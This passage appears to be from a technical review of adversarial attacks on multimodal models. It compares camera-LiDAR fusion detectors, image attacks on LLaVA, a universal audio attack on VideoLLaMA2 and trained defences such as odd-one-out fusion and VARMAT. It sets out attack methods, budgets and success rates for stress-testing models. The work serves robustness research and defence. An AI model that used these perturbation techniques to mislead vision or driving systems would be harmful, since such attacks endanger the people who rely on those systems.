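The strongest evidence for fusion comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They built four versions of the standard YOLOv4 detector, designed to differ as little as possible apart from their inputs. One used only the camera and another only LiDAR. The early-fusion version stacked the LiDAR data onto the image as extra channels, like additional colours. The late-fusion version ran a separate network on each sensor's data and joined the features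 shortly before the output. All four drew boxes on the image, a task called 2D detection that is possible with either sensor alone.

The models were tested on 202 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. On clean data, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Each attack changed one sensor's input, using PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget that capped how much each pixel's brightness could change or how far each LiDAR point could move. Some attacks could change the whole input, and others only the parts that showed cars.

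In all four combinations, the fusion models scored higher under attack than the model that used only the attacked sensor. The advantage was largest for early fusion when the attack covered the whole image, and for both types of fusion when the attack targeted LiDAR. Results on KITTI were similar.

The models may have resisted LiDAR attacks partly because they made little use of LiDAR. On KITTI, attacks on LiDAR barely affected the early-fusion model, and Wang, Wu and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on the image. Such a model is safe from LiDAR attacks for the same reason a camera-only model is, and it can't fall back on LiDAR when the camera fails.

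The LiDAR attack may also have been weak. As expected, image attacks did less harm when Wang, Wu and colleagues made them for one model and used them on another. But LiDAR attacks made for the model itself were as ineffective as transferred ones. The software turned the moved points into a complete depth map by filling each gap from the nearest point, which blurs the effect of each movement and may have left PGD with poor gradients. An older detector called AVOD, which receives the points as a bird's-eye-view map without that step, was more vulnerable through LiDAR than through the camera.

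### Early and late fusion compared

In Wang, Wu and colleagues' experiments, early-fusion models withstood whole-image attacks much better than late-fusion models when neither had been trained against attacks. The difference was negligible for the other three kinds of attack.

Late fusion did better in other experiments, including those on Ma's gold-price models and the video tests by Yang, Lin and colleagues. But the term covers different mechanisms. The late-fusion model in the video tests averaged its outputs, while the one that Wang, Wu and colleagues built concatenated features and passed them to further layers.

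The camera-radar results also don't show whether late or mid-level fusion is more robust. Zhou and colleagues tested only one late-fusion model, DORN, and vertical motion blur multiplied its error by 4.3. The same blur multiplied the errors of the two depth models with mid-level fusion by 2.7 and 5.1. A defender choosing between designs learns more from checking whether the fusion step limits each sensor's contribution than from knowing whether the fusion is classed as late or mid-level.

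### Training on attacks against one sensor

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. It is the standard defence for models with one input. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that it often made fusion models less robust when the attacks used in training covered only one sensor.

Training on whole-image attacks reduced the early-fusion model's clean score from 0.361 to 0.200. It also lowered the model's scores under attacks on the image, except very strong ones, against which every version did badly. The late-fusion model became somewhat more robust, but only to whole-image attacks. Early fusion lost most of its advantage over late fusion. The camera-only model became more robust to the attacks it had trained on.

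Training on LiDAR attacks helped the early-fusion model against attacks on the whole point cloud. But when an attack could move only the points on cars, the model without this training did better than every version that had it.

Training on whole-image attacks also made the models far more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually made them more vulnerable to image attacks, but to a lesser degree. The one exception was a late-fusion model trained on LiDAR attacks confined to cars, which withstood image attacks as well as before. A defender who trains a model against camera attacks therefore has to retest it against LiDAR attacks.

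These comparisons use the score that remains under attack, which mixes robustness with clean accuracy. Suppose an attack brings both the original early-fusion model and the trained one down to 0.15. The original has then lost 58 per cent of its clean score and the trained one only 25 per cent. The remaining score matters more for a car on the road, and by that measure the training failed, although the share lost would make it look like a success.

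Part of the trouble came from the attacks used in training. Training on attacks that can change any pixel makes a model too conservative, and one trained model drew a box around a car so large that it gave little idea of where the car ended. Training on attacks confined to cars reduced accuracy less and did less harm to the other sensor. Training on attacks against both sensors at once also helped. It made early fusion somewhat more robust than the original model to attacks on the whole image or point cloud, but late fusion still did worse than the original under image attacks. The training used one-step attacks to save time, while the tests used PGD, so stronger training attacks might have given a better result.

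Tu and colleagues had more success with training on the rooftop object, which affects both sensors at once. Combined with a method for cleaning up image features, this training reduced the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43.2 to 3.6 per cent and lowered average precision by less than one point. False detections fell only from 11.8 to 7.5 per cent, because they come partly from faulty matching of image pixels to distant LiDAR points. The test used the same type of attack as the training, and Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to other types.

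### Why the studies disagree

Which sensor matters most depends on the task. In 2D detection, the camera is the better single sensor, scoring 0.322 to LiDAR's 0.238 in Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests. 3D detection also requires distances, and LiDAR does far better at it, scoring 0.649 to the camera's 0.227 for BEVFusion-PKU. A finding about attacks on "the main sensor" therefore concerns the camera in 2D detection but LiDAR in 3D detection.

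A model's architecture and the form of its data can matter as much as whether it has a second sensor. If an attacker shifts a LiDAR point, the shift partly disappears when software fills in a depth map but remains in a bird's-eye-view map. In a cascaded model, detections from the camera image determine which LiDAR points go to the next stage, so if the camera stage misses a car, the LiDAR points on that car are never processed there.

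Attack budgets differ in kind as well as size. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained against LiDAR attacks, they let each point move by up to 0.3 metres. The limit that Yang, Lin and colleagues set for their depth maps could allow an error of 5 metres, and their fused car detector's performance collapsed. For the camera, Wang, Wu and colleagues allowed faint changes to the image, which represents an intruder who alters the data and wants to go unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues allowed any colours within a small patch, which represents someone who puts up a poster.

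The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion even when everything else is the same. Suppose an attack on the camera reduces a camera-only model's score from 0.32 to 0.05 and a fused model's from 0.36 to 0.15, while a LiDAR-only model scores 0.24 and isn't affected. Under attack, the fused model scores three times as high as the camera-only model but lower than the LiDAR-only model, so adding the camera to LiDAR has made the car less safe. Two conclusions that seem to conflict can therefore both be true of one model. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared fusion with a camera-only model and concluded that fusion helps, while Yang, Lin and colleagues emphasised the comparison with a LiDAR-only model and concluded that ordinary fusion gives little protection.

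In tests by Tu and colleagues on KITTI, an object optimised against LiDAR alone hid 31.9 per cent of cars from a LiDAR-only detector and 8.0 per cent from the fused one, so adding the camera greatly reduced the attack's success. But an object optimised against both sensors hid 32.8 per cent of cars from the fused detector, which cancels the camera's benefit if the attacker can choose the object's colours as well as its shape. On XENITH, the strongest attack on the fused detector hid 43.2 per cent of cars, compared with 23.8 per cent for the strongest attack on the LiDAR-only detector.

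All of these comparisons require single-sensor models, and Zhou and colleagues tested none. The benchmark *Unity is Strength?* (2024) is better suited to them because it tests seven fusion models and five single-sensor models against the same five types of LiDAR attack and six types of camera attack, all based on physical interference with sensors. Like the camera-radar tests, it corrupts recorded data, so its scores are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve.

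The most useful baseline for a defender is usually the system the car would have without the sensor being assessed. Adding cameras to BEVFusion-PKU's LiDAR raised its clean score from 0.649 to 0.679 across nuScenes, but also exposed the model to a patch that cut its score by 57 per cent at one junction. Whether the cameras are worth adding depends on how often the car would meet such a patch, which no test of the model can measure.

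## Testing models that combine language with images, sound or video

Some multimodal models answer questions about pictures and recordings in ordinary language. A defender can test them by attacking one modality at a time, as with a car's sensors, but the results are harder to interpret. This is because text enters the model in a different form from images and sound, and because the output is usually free text, so a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

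### Continuous inputs and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often test, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches. An image encoder named CLIP turns the patches into features, and a small network converts those into vectors of the same length as the text vectors. The language model then processes the text and image vectors as one sequence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* that images often supply about 80 per cent of this sequence. Models that accept sound treat it in much the same way.

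An attacker who controls the image can use PGD as usual, following the gradient to change every pixel slightly. Text tokens are discrete, so an attacker who can only type can't make such small changes. They can use gradients to find promising replacement tokens, but still have to try them.

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, compared changing input tokens with changing activation vectors on a text-only model with 70 million parameters. Both attacks tried to make the model continue a text with tokens that Fort had picked at random. The token attack tried every entry in a vocabulary of about 50,000 at each position it controlled. It needed about 12 positions, or some 600,000 trials, to dictate one output token half the time. Changing the vector at a single position dictated about 24 tokens with 300 gradient steps.

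The comparison allowed those vectors to change by any amount, but an attacker who controls an image can change them only through the encoder and within a pixel budget. The comparison therefore exaggerates the advantage of controlling an image.

### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

An attack on the image usually tries to make a reference answer unlikely. If $x$ is the image, $p$ the question and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the reference answer, the attacker looks for

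$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{t} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1},\; x + \delta,\; p\big).$$

If an attack makes one wording unlikely, the model may still answer correctly in other words. For example, if the reference caption is "a dog on a beach", the model may switch to "a puppy by the sea".

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, and the attack success rate can be measured for them as it is for a classifier. For captions, many studies use CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Good captioning models score around 100, but no formula converts a drop in CIDEr into an attack success rate. Other studies use a second language model to judge whether a description is correct, so the result depends on how strict that judge is.

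An attacker may also try to make the model produce one particular output. Success is easy to recognise in these targeted attacks, but they are harder than causing an error of any kind, so a model that resists them may still give wrong answers under an untargeted attack.

### Image attacks on LLaVA

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked the image given to LLaVA and left the text alone. They used 500 images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering. Their single attack ran a version of PGD for 100 steps against one reference answer. A stronger, combined attack used several reference answers, then tried again at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

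The table gives averages over the datasets for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. FARE is a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks while keeping its features close to the original's. The last two rows use an encoder that was trained on a very large collection of images with text to resist attacks. In the last row, the rest of LLaVA was also trained on attacked images.

| Image encoder | Captions (CIDEr): clean | Single attack | Combined attack | Questions (% correct): clean | Single attack | Combined attack |
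|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| Same, with LLaVA trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

Standard LLaVA has almost no resistance to attack. With the best encoder and training, it keeps about 60 per cent of its accuracy on questions and just under half of its captioning score under attack. Training on attacked images did not help when LLaVA had the standard encoder. This training cut the captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the combined attack still reduced performance to zero.

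FARE keeps 45 per cent of its captioning score under the single attack but only 15 per cent under the combined one, so a defender who ran only the single attack would have thought it a fairly good defence. Standard LLaVA still got 12.5 per cent of its answers right under the single attack, but it got all of those wrong under the combined attack.

Malik and colleagues also added random noise to the image before LLaVA processed it. This raised the standard model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker accounted for noise. They caution that the noise does not protect against an attacker who has full knowledge and adapts to the defence, so anyone testing this defence should report what the attacker knows.

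These results provide little evidence about whether a clean second modality protects a model. The instruction "describe this picture" contains no information about the picture, so the clean text could not have corrected a misleading image. A test of fusion needs a second input that contains some of the same evidence as the attacked one.

### One sound added to every video

A study of video with sound comes closer to such a test. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain and colleagues altered only the sound, leaving the video and the question unchanged. They trained one ten-second sound for all clips, rather than a new one for each, and added it to every soundtrack, repeating it when a clip was longer.

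The researchers mainly targeted VideoLLaMA2, an open model for video and sound. They tried six objectives and an equally weighted combination of all six. One objective lowers the probability of the right answer, and another pushes the sound encoder's features away from their values for clean sound. Three act on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a language model's sequence draws on the others. The last pushes the model's internal values away from those for clean sound.

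The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each attack made wrong. AVQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, Music-AVQA contains short questions about musical performances, and AVSD contains requests to describe videos filmed at home. Hussain and colleagues trained all the attack sounds on AVQA.

| What the attack aims to do | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
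| Make the right answer unlikely | 10.3 | 10.7 | 50.4 |
| Change the sound encoder's features | 89.1 | 12.9 | 57.0 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7 | 7.9 | 49.3 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2 | 9.8 | 43.9 |
| Make attention random | 17.2 | 9.8 | 45.7 |
| Change the model's internal values | 15.1 | 10.3 | 41.5 |
| All six together | 96.0 | 13.8 | 59.5 |

On AVQA, the combined attack cut accuracy from 95.6 to 3.9 per cent. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score much higher, so the model must have systematically picked wrong options or given answers that were not on the list. Its average confidence fell only slightly, from 0.93 on clean sound to 0.85, so a monitor that flags uncertain answers would miss most of these errors.

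The attack seems to work partly by making the model rely more on sound. Average attention to the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2 on the study's scale, while attention to the video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. This appears to be the case described in an earlier section, where an attacker raises the weight of the modality under attack as well as changing its content.

*SoundBreak* does not report how VideoLLaMA2 performs with the sound switched off. Many AVQA questions need both sound and picture, so simply removing the sound might cause some of the loss in accuracy. But the model scored far below chance, so the altered sound probably did more harm than silence would have.

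### Low success on music and near-uniform success on descriptions

VideoLLaMA2 is not robust on music, even though the combined attack succeeded only 13.8 per cent of the time on Music-AVQA. When Hussain and colleagues trained the encoder attack on Music-AVQA instead, it succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time there and 2.3 per cent on AVQA. One shared sound seems to work only on the kind of recording it was trained on, so a defender has to train the attack on recordings like those the system will receive.

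The AVSD success rates may greatly overstate the harm. All seven attacks have rates between 41 and 60 per cent, including several that barely worked on AVQA. Attacks trained on music changed only about 2 per cent of AVQA answers but counted as successes on 22 to 31 per cent of AVSD descriptions. A language model classified each description as correct or incorrect, and a small change of wording may have been enough to change the classification. Hussain and colleagues could have measured this effect by adding an untrained sound of the same loudness and counting how often the classification changed.

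### When a larger budget barely helps

Hussain and colleagues also varied the budget for the encoder attack. The attack succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time at a budget of 0.3, 51.9 per cent at 0.7 and 73.5 per cent at 1.0. They describe the effect as non-monotonic, although these three rates rise with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.7 added under three percentage points, while raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 added about 22.

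The most likely explanation is a weak search. In the main experiment, the same objective reached 89.1 per cent on AVQA, and no experiment used a budget above 1.0. If the budget runs also used AVQA, the sound from the main experiment was an allowed attack at 1.0, so the run that reached 73.5 per cent at that budget missed a stronger attack. Each run stopped once its training loss had not improved for ten passes over the data, which can happen when the search is stuck.

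The image results contain a milder example from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. Under the single attack, standard LLaVA's accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.5 per cent, when the limit on pixel changes doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. The combined attack reduced accuracy to zero.

A simple precaution is to start the search at each budget from the best perturbation found at the next smaller budget, and to keep that perturbation if the search finds nothing better. The success rate on the data used for the search then cannot fall as the budget grows. This removes one source of misleading curves, but it does not prove that the search is strong.

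More searching can also change which attack looks best. In the table, the objective that makes the right answer unlikely scored 10.3 per cent after 300,000 updates on 2,000 clips. It reached 93.2 per cent with 10,000 clips and 500,000 updates, and 64.1 per cent even with 1,000 clips and 200,000 updates, fewer of both than in the table. Hussain and colleagues found that success depended on the starting point, which may explain the difference. They conclude from the table that the sound encoder is the model's weakest point, but the table may only show which attack happened to train well.

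### What the transfer results measure

Hussain and colleagues tested whether a sound trained against one model also worked on others, using VideoLLaMA2 and two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. It worked less than 5 per cent of the time on any other model, and they conclude that attacks transfer poorly.

But they used the right-answer objective in its weak form, which succeeded only 10.3, 5.1 and 4.4 per cent of the time on the models the sounds were made for. The sound trained on VideoLLaMA2 fooled Qwen 2.5 Omni 4.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the sound made for that model. The experiment therefore has little power to detect transfer. A better test would have been to play the other two models the sound that reached 96 per cent.

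The headline figure of 96 per cent also applies only to VideoLLaMA2. The encoder attack barely changed the features produced by Qwen 3 Omni's own encoder. Their average similarity to the clean features was 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. Qwen 3 Omni may be more robust, or the attack may have needed more tuning.

Adversarial images made for one model can also fool another. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a March 2026 survey, describes work by Dong and colleagues in which images made to fool openly available encoders also made Google's Bard misdescribe them. Keeping a model's weights secret may not protect it from adversarial audio either.

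### How loud the added sound is

Soundtrack values in the experiment range from −1 to 1, so even the smallest budget, 0.3, lets the attacker change each value by up to 30 per cent of the maximum amplitude. *SoundBreak* measures loudness as the ratio, in decibels, of the original signal's energy to the energy of everything else. The combined attack scored −6.2 dB, so the added part had about four times the energy of the original. In the encoder attack, the added part had 1.5 times the energy of the original.

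Listeners would hear both. The paper describes some of its attacks as having low perceptual distortion, but it reports no listening test. Its distortion measure was designed for images and was applied to a picture of the sound's frequencies. However, the sound began as a recording of ringing bells, so people might take it for part of the scene. Audibility hardly matters when a system processes recordings without a human listener.

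Hussain and colleagues list other limits. The attacker knew everything about the model and added the sound to the files digitally. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker in a room would add echoes and background noise, and recordings are often compressed. Any of these might weaken the attack.

### Uneven testing across modalities

Researchers have studied attacks that use sound much less than those that use images. The March 2026 survey tabulates 65 studies of attacks on multimodal language models. Of these, 58 involve images or video, including four specifically about video, and nine involve sound. Only 20 mainly concern wrong perceptions and answers. The rest cover attacks meant to defeat safety training, take control of a model's actions or corrupt its training data.

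The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out many recent preprints and undercounts sound studies. Still, a lack of published sound attacks on a model is poor evidence that its sound input is safe. Image attacks are also more mature. Malik and colleagues could use an established series of increasingly strong attacks, whereas the sound study had to develop its own objectives, and the same objective produced very different success rates.

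### Fort's law and its bits-per-bit figure

With so little direct testing, a way to estimate risk from the number of inputs under the attacker's control would be useful. The closest candidate is the linear law that Fort proposed in 2023, mentioned earlier. Its full form is

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}.$$

The attacker controls a fraction $f$ of the numbers in the vectors at $a$ positions, and the same change has to work on $n$ different texts. The result, $t_{\max}$, is the output length at which the model produces half of the attacker's chosen tokens correctly. The constant $\kappa$ differs between models.

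The linear law held up well in Fort's experiments. On the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, all 12 combinations of $a$, $f$ and $n$ that Fort tried fell close to a line with $\kappa = 128$. On the smallest Pythia model, the attack lost no strength with up to 100 tokens between the altered vector and the output, and was about a third as strong with 2,000.

To compare models, Fort calculates how many bits of input the attacker must control for each bit of output:

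$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V},$$

where each vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens. For the smallest Pythia model, one vector has $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits. It controls 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so $\chi$ is about 21.7.

According to the paper's summary, $\chi$ is remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. In the paper's table, the five Pythia models range from 15.0 to 25.0, but the other three models score 26.8, 28.9 and 49.0. Three of the eight models use vectors of 2,048 numbers. By altering one vector, an attacker can dictate 43 tokens in the first, 78 in the second and 128 in the third. Vector size is the same in all three, so something else accounts for the threefold difference.

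On the same model, attacks through tokens took 8.3 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 21.7 for attacks through vectors. Fort considers these figures close, because a vector has more than 500 times as many bits as a token. Per bit, though, token input had 2.6 times the effect of vector input, perhaps because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

### Later work on the same question

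No published study appears to have tested Fort's law on a model that accepts images or sound. The closest later work is *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), which trains one input vector to make a language model reproduce a long text. According to the paper, a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

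The 1,568 tokens in its title are about 12 times the most that Fort dictated with one vector. The models differ, and a language model can predict part of an ordinary text without help but can't predict Fort's random tokens. Longer training of the vector may also explain some of the gap. In that case, $\chi$ depends on how hard the attacker searches as well as on the model's resistance.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) varied model size and the attacker's computing power, but not the number of inputs the attacker controlled. They found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, so large models need testing too.

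### How far a count of inputs carries over

The scaling rule for classifiers starts from a full-access test, which applies one budget to every input. A model that takes text and images has no such test, because a budget of 8/255 limits changes to pixel values and can't be applied to tokens. A defender could change the text vectors as if they were pixels, but the result wouldn't apply to most systems, where attackers can't change those vectors directly.

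Even when the attacker controls only the image, counting the inputs leaves out the factors that matter most to the risk. Standard CLIP and FARE have the same design, and Malik and colleagues tested them with the same image size and attack budget. Under the combined attack, LLaVA answered none of the questions correctly with standard CLIP and 14.2 per cent with FARE. In *SoundBreak*, the same 160,000 values of added sound overturned 96.0 per cent of correct answers on one benchmark and 13.8 per cent on another.

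Fort's law has no perturbation budget, so it doesn't distinguish a fragile encoder from a robust one, and counting the bits in a bounded perturbation doesn't fix this. If each pixel value can move by up to eight levels in either direction, it can take 17 values, which is about 4.1 bits, so a LLaVA image gives the attacker about 1.4 million bits. With 20 bits of input for each bit of output, that would be enough to dictate more than 4,000 tokens, whichever encoder LLaVA uses.

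Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found a case in which the risk can rise as the count falls. To save computing time, some systems rank the image's vectors by importance and discard the lowest-ranked. Suppose a sequence has 80 image vectors and 20 text vectors, and the system keeps a tenth of the image vectors. The image's share of the sequence falls from 80 to 29 per cent, so by this measure an attacker who controls the image should be weaker. In their tests with random noise on the image, however, performance fell further as the system kept fewer vectors. Most of the loss disappeared when they made the system use the ranking from the clean image, so the noise reduced performance mainly by changing which vectors the system kept.

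They then designed attacks on the ranking itself. These attacks produced an average gap of 47.6 per cent between the harm with and without compression, compared with 2.4 per cent for existing attacks. Compression need not always increase the harm, since *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) cites a method that improves robustness by discarding image vectors that match the content poorly.

The scaling rule may still be useful within one continuous modality. If an attacker can change a scattered tenth of an image's pixels, the defender could measure the image-only curve and use its value at a tenth of the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Nobody has checked this on models that produce text. The rule also may not hold for a sticker or logo, which covers a block of pixels, possibly on the object the question is about.

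Gradient shares are a better guide to the relative danger of image and sound, provided each has its own budget. The defender can define the score gap as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. But when a system discards vectors, the abrupt choice of which to keep has no usable gradient, so gradient shares don't capture attacks on the ranking behind that choice. For those systems, the defender needs to attack each modality directly, at every compression setting in use. Some systems discard more vectors under heavy load, so an image that is harmless in an offline test may cause an error when the system is busy.

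## Training a model to discount a manipulated input

If the tests show that an attacker can do too much damage through one input, the defender can retrain the model. Most trained defences either teach the model to recognise an input that doesn't fit with the rest, or make it react less to small changes.

Yang and colleagues retrain the fusion step so it can leave out an input that disagrees with the others. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* uses a method called VARMAT to reduce the model's sensitivity to every modality. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) change how a model represents sound and images, and clean up the features before fusing them.

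| Defence | What it changes | What it assumes the attacker can change | Attacks in training | Attacks in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out | The fusion step | One input out of three or more | One raw input at a time | Ten-step PGD on one raw input, or word swaps in text |
| VARMAT | How strongly the loss reacts to each modality's features | Every modality's features, in proportion to their size | One-step attacks on features | One-step and ten-step attacks on features |
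| Separated features with a memory bank | The training loss, plus a clean-up step | Sound, image or both | None | One-step and ten-step attacks on raw inputs |

### The odd-one-out defence

Yang and colleagues start from a trained model with $k$ modalities. Each input $x_i$ has its own network, which turns it into features $z_i$, and a fusion step combines the features. They leave these networks unchanged and add two parts to the fusion step.

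One part is the odd-one-out network, which receives the features of all the modalities and produces $k+1$ probabilities. The probability $o_i$ is its estimate that modality $i$ has changed, and $o_{k+1}$ is its estimate that every input is clean. The other part is a set of $k+1$ fusion branches. Branch $e_i$ combines every modality except $i$, while $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The model adds up the branches' outputs, weighted by the matching probabilities:

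$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z).$$

If the camera's features don't fit with those from LiDAR and radar, the branch that omits the camera should get most of the weight.

The weighting doesn't fully remove the camera's influence. Suppose the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera is the manipulated input, and the branch without the camera favours the right answer by a margin of 4 points. The other three branches all use the camera and share the remaining 0.1. If an attacker can push their margins to −50, the total is $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 50 = -1.4$, and the model gets the answer wrong. Training therefore has to teach the network to spot the attack and also keep the branches from producing such extreme values.

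Each training step begins with a clean example, for which the right output from the odd-one-out network is "no change". PGD then attacks each modality in turn, using gradients that pass through the new parts, so the attack takes the defence into account. No one has to label the data by hand, because the training program knows which input it altered. With $L$ as the ordinary loss for the task, the total is

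$$\big[L_{\text{clean}} - \log o_{k+1}\big] + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[L_{i\text{ attacked}} - \log o_i\big].$$

This loss trains only the new fusion step, which contains about 3 per cent of the parameters in the car detector but 65 per cent in the model for kitchen videos.

The table shows average precision for cars and the percentage of correct answers for the other two tasks. The "trained gate" is an earlier design that multiplies each modality's features by a learned weight. Yang and colleagues trained it on single-modality attacks too, but not to identify the attacked input.

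| Task | Attacked input | No defence | Trained gate | Odd-one-out | Trained without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | None | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Actions | None | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
| | Video frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
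| | Sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Sentiment | None | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| | Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The defence recovers most of the lost performance and reduces performance on clean data only slightly. The drop from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars is within the variation between splits of the validation data. In all nine cases, however, the defended model does worse under attack than a model trained without the attacked input. If an attacker can reach only the camera, and the other sensors are good enough without it, leaving the camera out is safer. The defence is more useful when the attacker could choose any one of the inputs.

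### Why redundancy helps

The defence works best on cars because the three inputs contain nearly the same information. A detector using only one input scores 92.9, 87.0 or 88.3, while one using all three scores 93.5. For kitchen actions, single-input models are right on 18.7, 19.0 and 12.1 per cent of clips, while the full model is right on 30.2 per cent. Video is the best input for naming the object, and motion is the best for naming the verb.

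A wrong input is harder to detect when the inputs overlap less. The odd-one-out network was right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on cars, whether the inputs were clean or attacked. On kitchen clips, it was right for 73 to 89 per cent of attacked clips and 67 per cent of clean ones, and it wrongly reported an attack on the other third of clean clips.

The remaining inputs also substitute less well for the missing one. A model trained without video frames is right on 21.9 per cent of kitchen clips, so the loss of the video accounts for about 8 points of the 13-point drop from 30.2 to 16.8 per cent. The other 5 points are lost because the model can't identify with certainty which input to leave out.

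Yang and colleagues also replaced the odd-one-out network with one that gave random outputs. Performance under attack fell to between 1 and 18 for cars and to zero for actions, so the gains on these two tasks depend on identifying the attacked input. On sentiment, however, the model with random outputs was still right on 74.5 per cent of clips under a sound attack, slightly more than with the real network, and on 61.7 and 63.0 per cent under video and text attacks. Much of the improvement on sentiment therefore came from training the fusion step on attacked examples. The real network still helped on clean clips, where accuracy was 82.0 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent with random outputs.

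Comparing the modalities' final predictions was less effective than comparing their features. Average precision fell from 85.1 to 77.6 for cars under a camera attack, and from 84.7 to 44.9 for cyclists under an attack on stereo depth. The features probably contain context that helps identify the attacked input and is missing from a list of boxes or class scores.

Yang and colleagues' comparison with ordinary adversarial training needs caution. When they trained the whole sentiment model on attacks, it was right on 61.2 per cent of clean clips but 69.9 to 74.4 per cent of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the strongest attack can't raise accuracy. These attacks must therefore have been far from the worst case, and the model's accuracy under the strongest attack is at most 61.2 per cent.

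The tests of the odd-one-out defence have the same limits as the tests on the undefended models, such as a single budget per input. The attack aimed only to increase the task's loss. An attack that also tried to make the odd-one-out network flag a clean modality as the odd one might do more harm.

The defence also needs at least three inputs, since a disagreement between two doesn't show which is wrong. With three inputs, it relies on the attacker changing only one. An object that misleads both camera and LiDAR, like those described earlier, could make the radar look like the manipulated input.

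### VARMAT's measure of vulnerability

VARMAT doesn't try to identify the attacked modality. It uses the first-order calculation from the section on gradient shares, applied to the training loss and to encoded features. The attacker may change each modality's features by a fraction $\lambda$ of their size, so the budget is $\varepsilon_m = \lambda \|x_m\|$, where $x_m$ now stands for features. A small attack on modality $m$ then raises the loss by about

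$$\lambda\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\, \|x_m\|.$$

A modality's vulnerability is the same product without $\lambda$, the gradient norm times the feature norm. Suppose a model's sound features have a norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.3, while its text features have a norm of 2 and a gradient norm of 1. The vulnerability is then 3 for sound and 2 for text, even though the text gradient is more than three times as large. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the vulnerability of every modality.

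Training then adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|.$$

The penalty leaves out the feature norm because, as described earlier, a model can reduce the product just by shrinking its features. Modalities with large gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training should concentrate on them. VARMAT combines this penalty with fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step attacks on all modalities.

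*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* compared aiming the training attacks at the most vulnerable modality with attacking all the modalities equally. It tested both on CMU-MOSEI, a collection of filmed opinions, using four versions of fast adversarial training. Targeting the most vulnerable modality gave worse results in three of the four. This fits the finding by Wang, Wu and colleagues that training against attacks on one sensor can weaken a model against attacks on another.

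### How large VARMAT's gains are

The paper's summary gives gains of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 per cent on three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the best result among several combinations of training method and attack. Accuracy under attack rose from 55.8 to 68.5 per cent on CMU-MOSEI, from 35.8 to 58.0 per cent on UR-FUNNY, which tests whether a model recognises humour, and from 1.6 to 12.7 per cent on AVMNIST, which combines images with sound. On AVMNIST, the model still failed on most attacked inputs, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 67.7 to 62.2 per cent.

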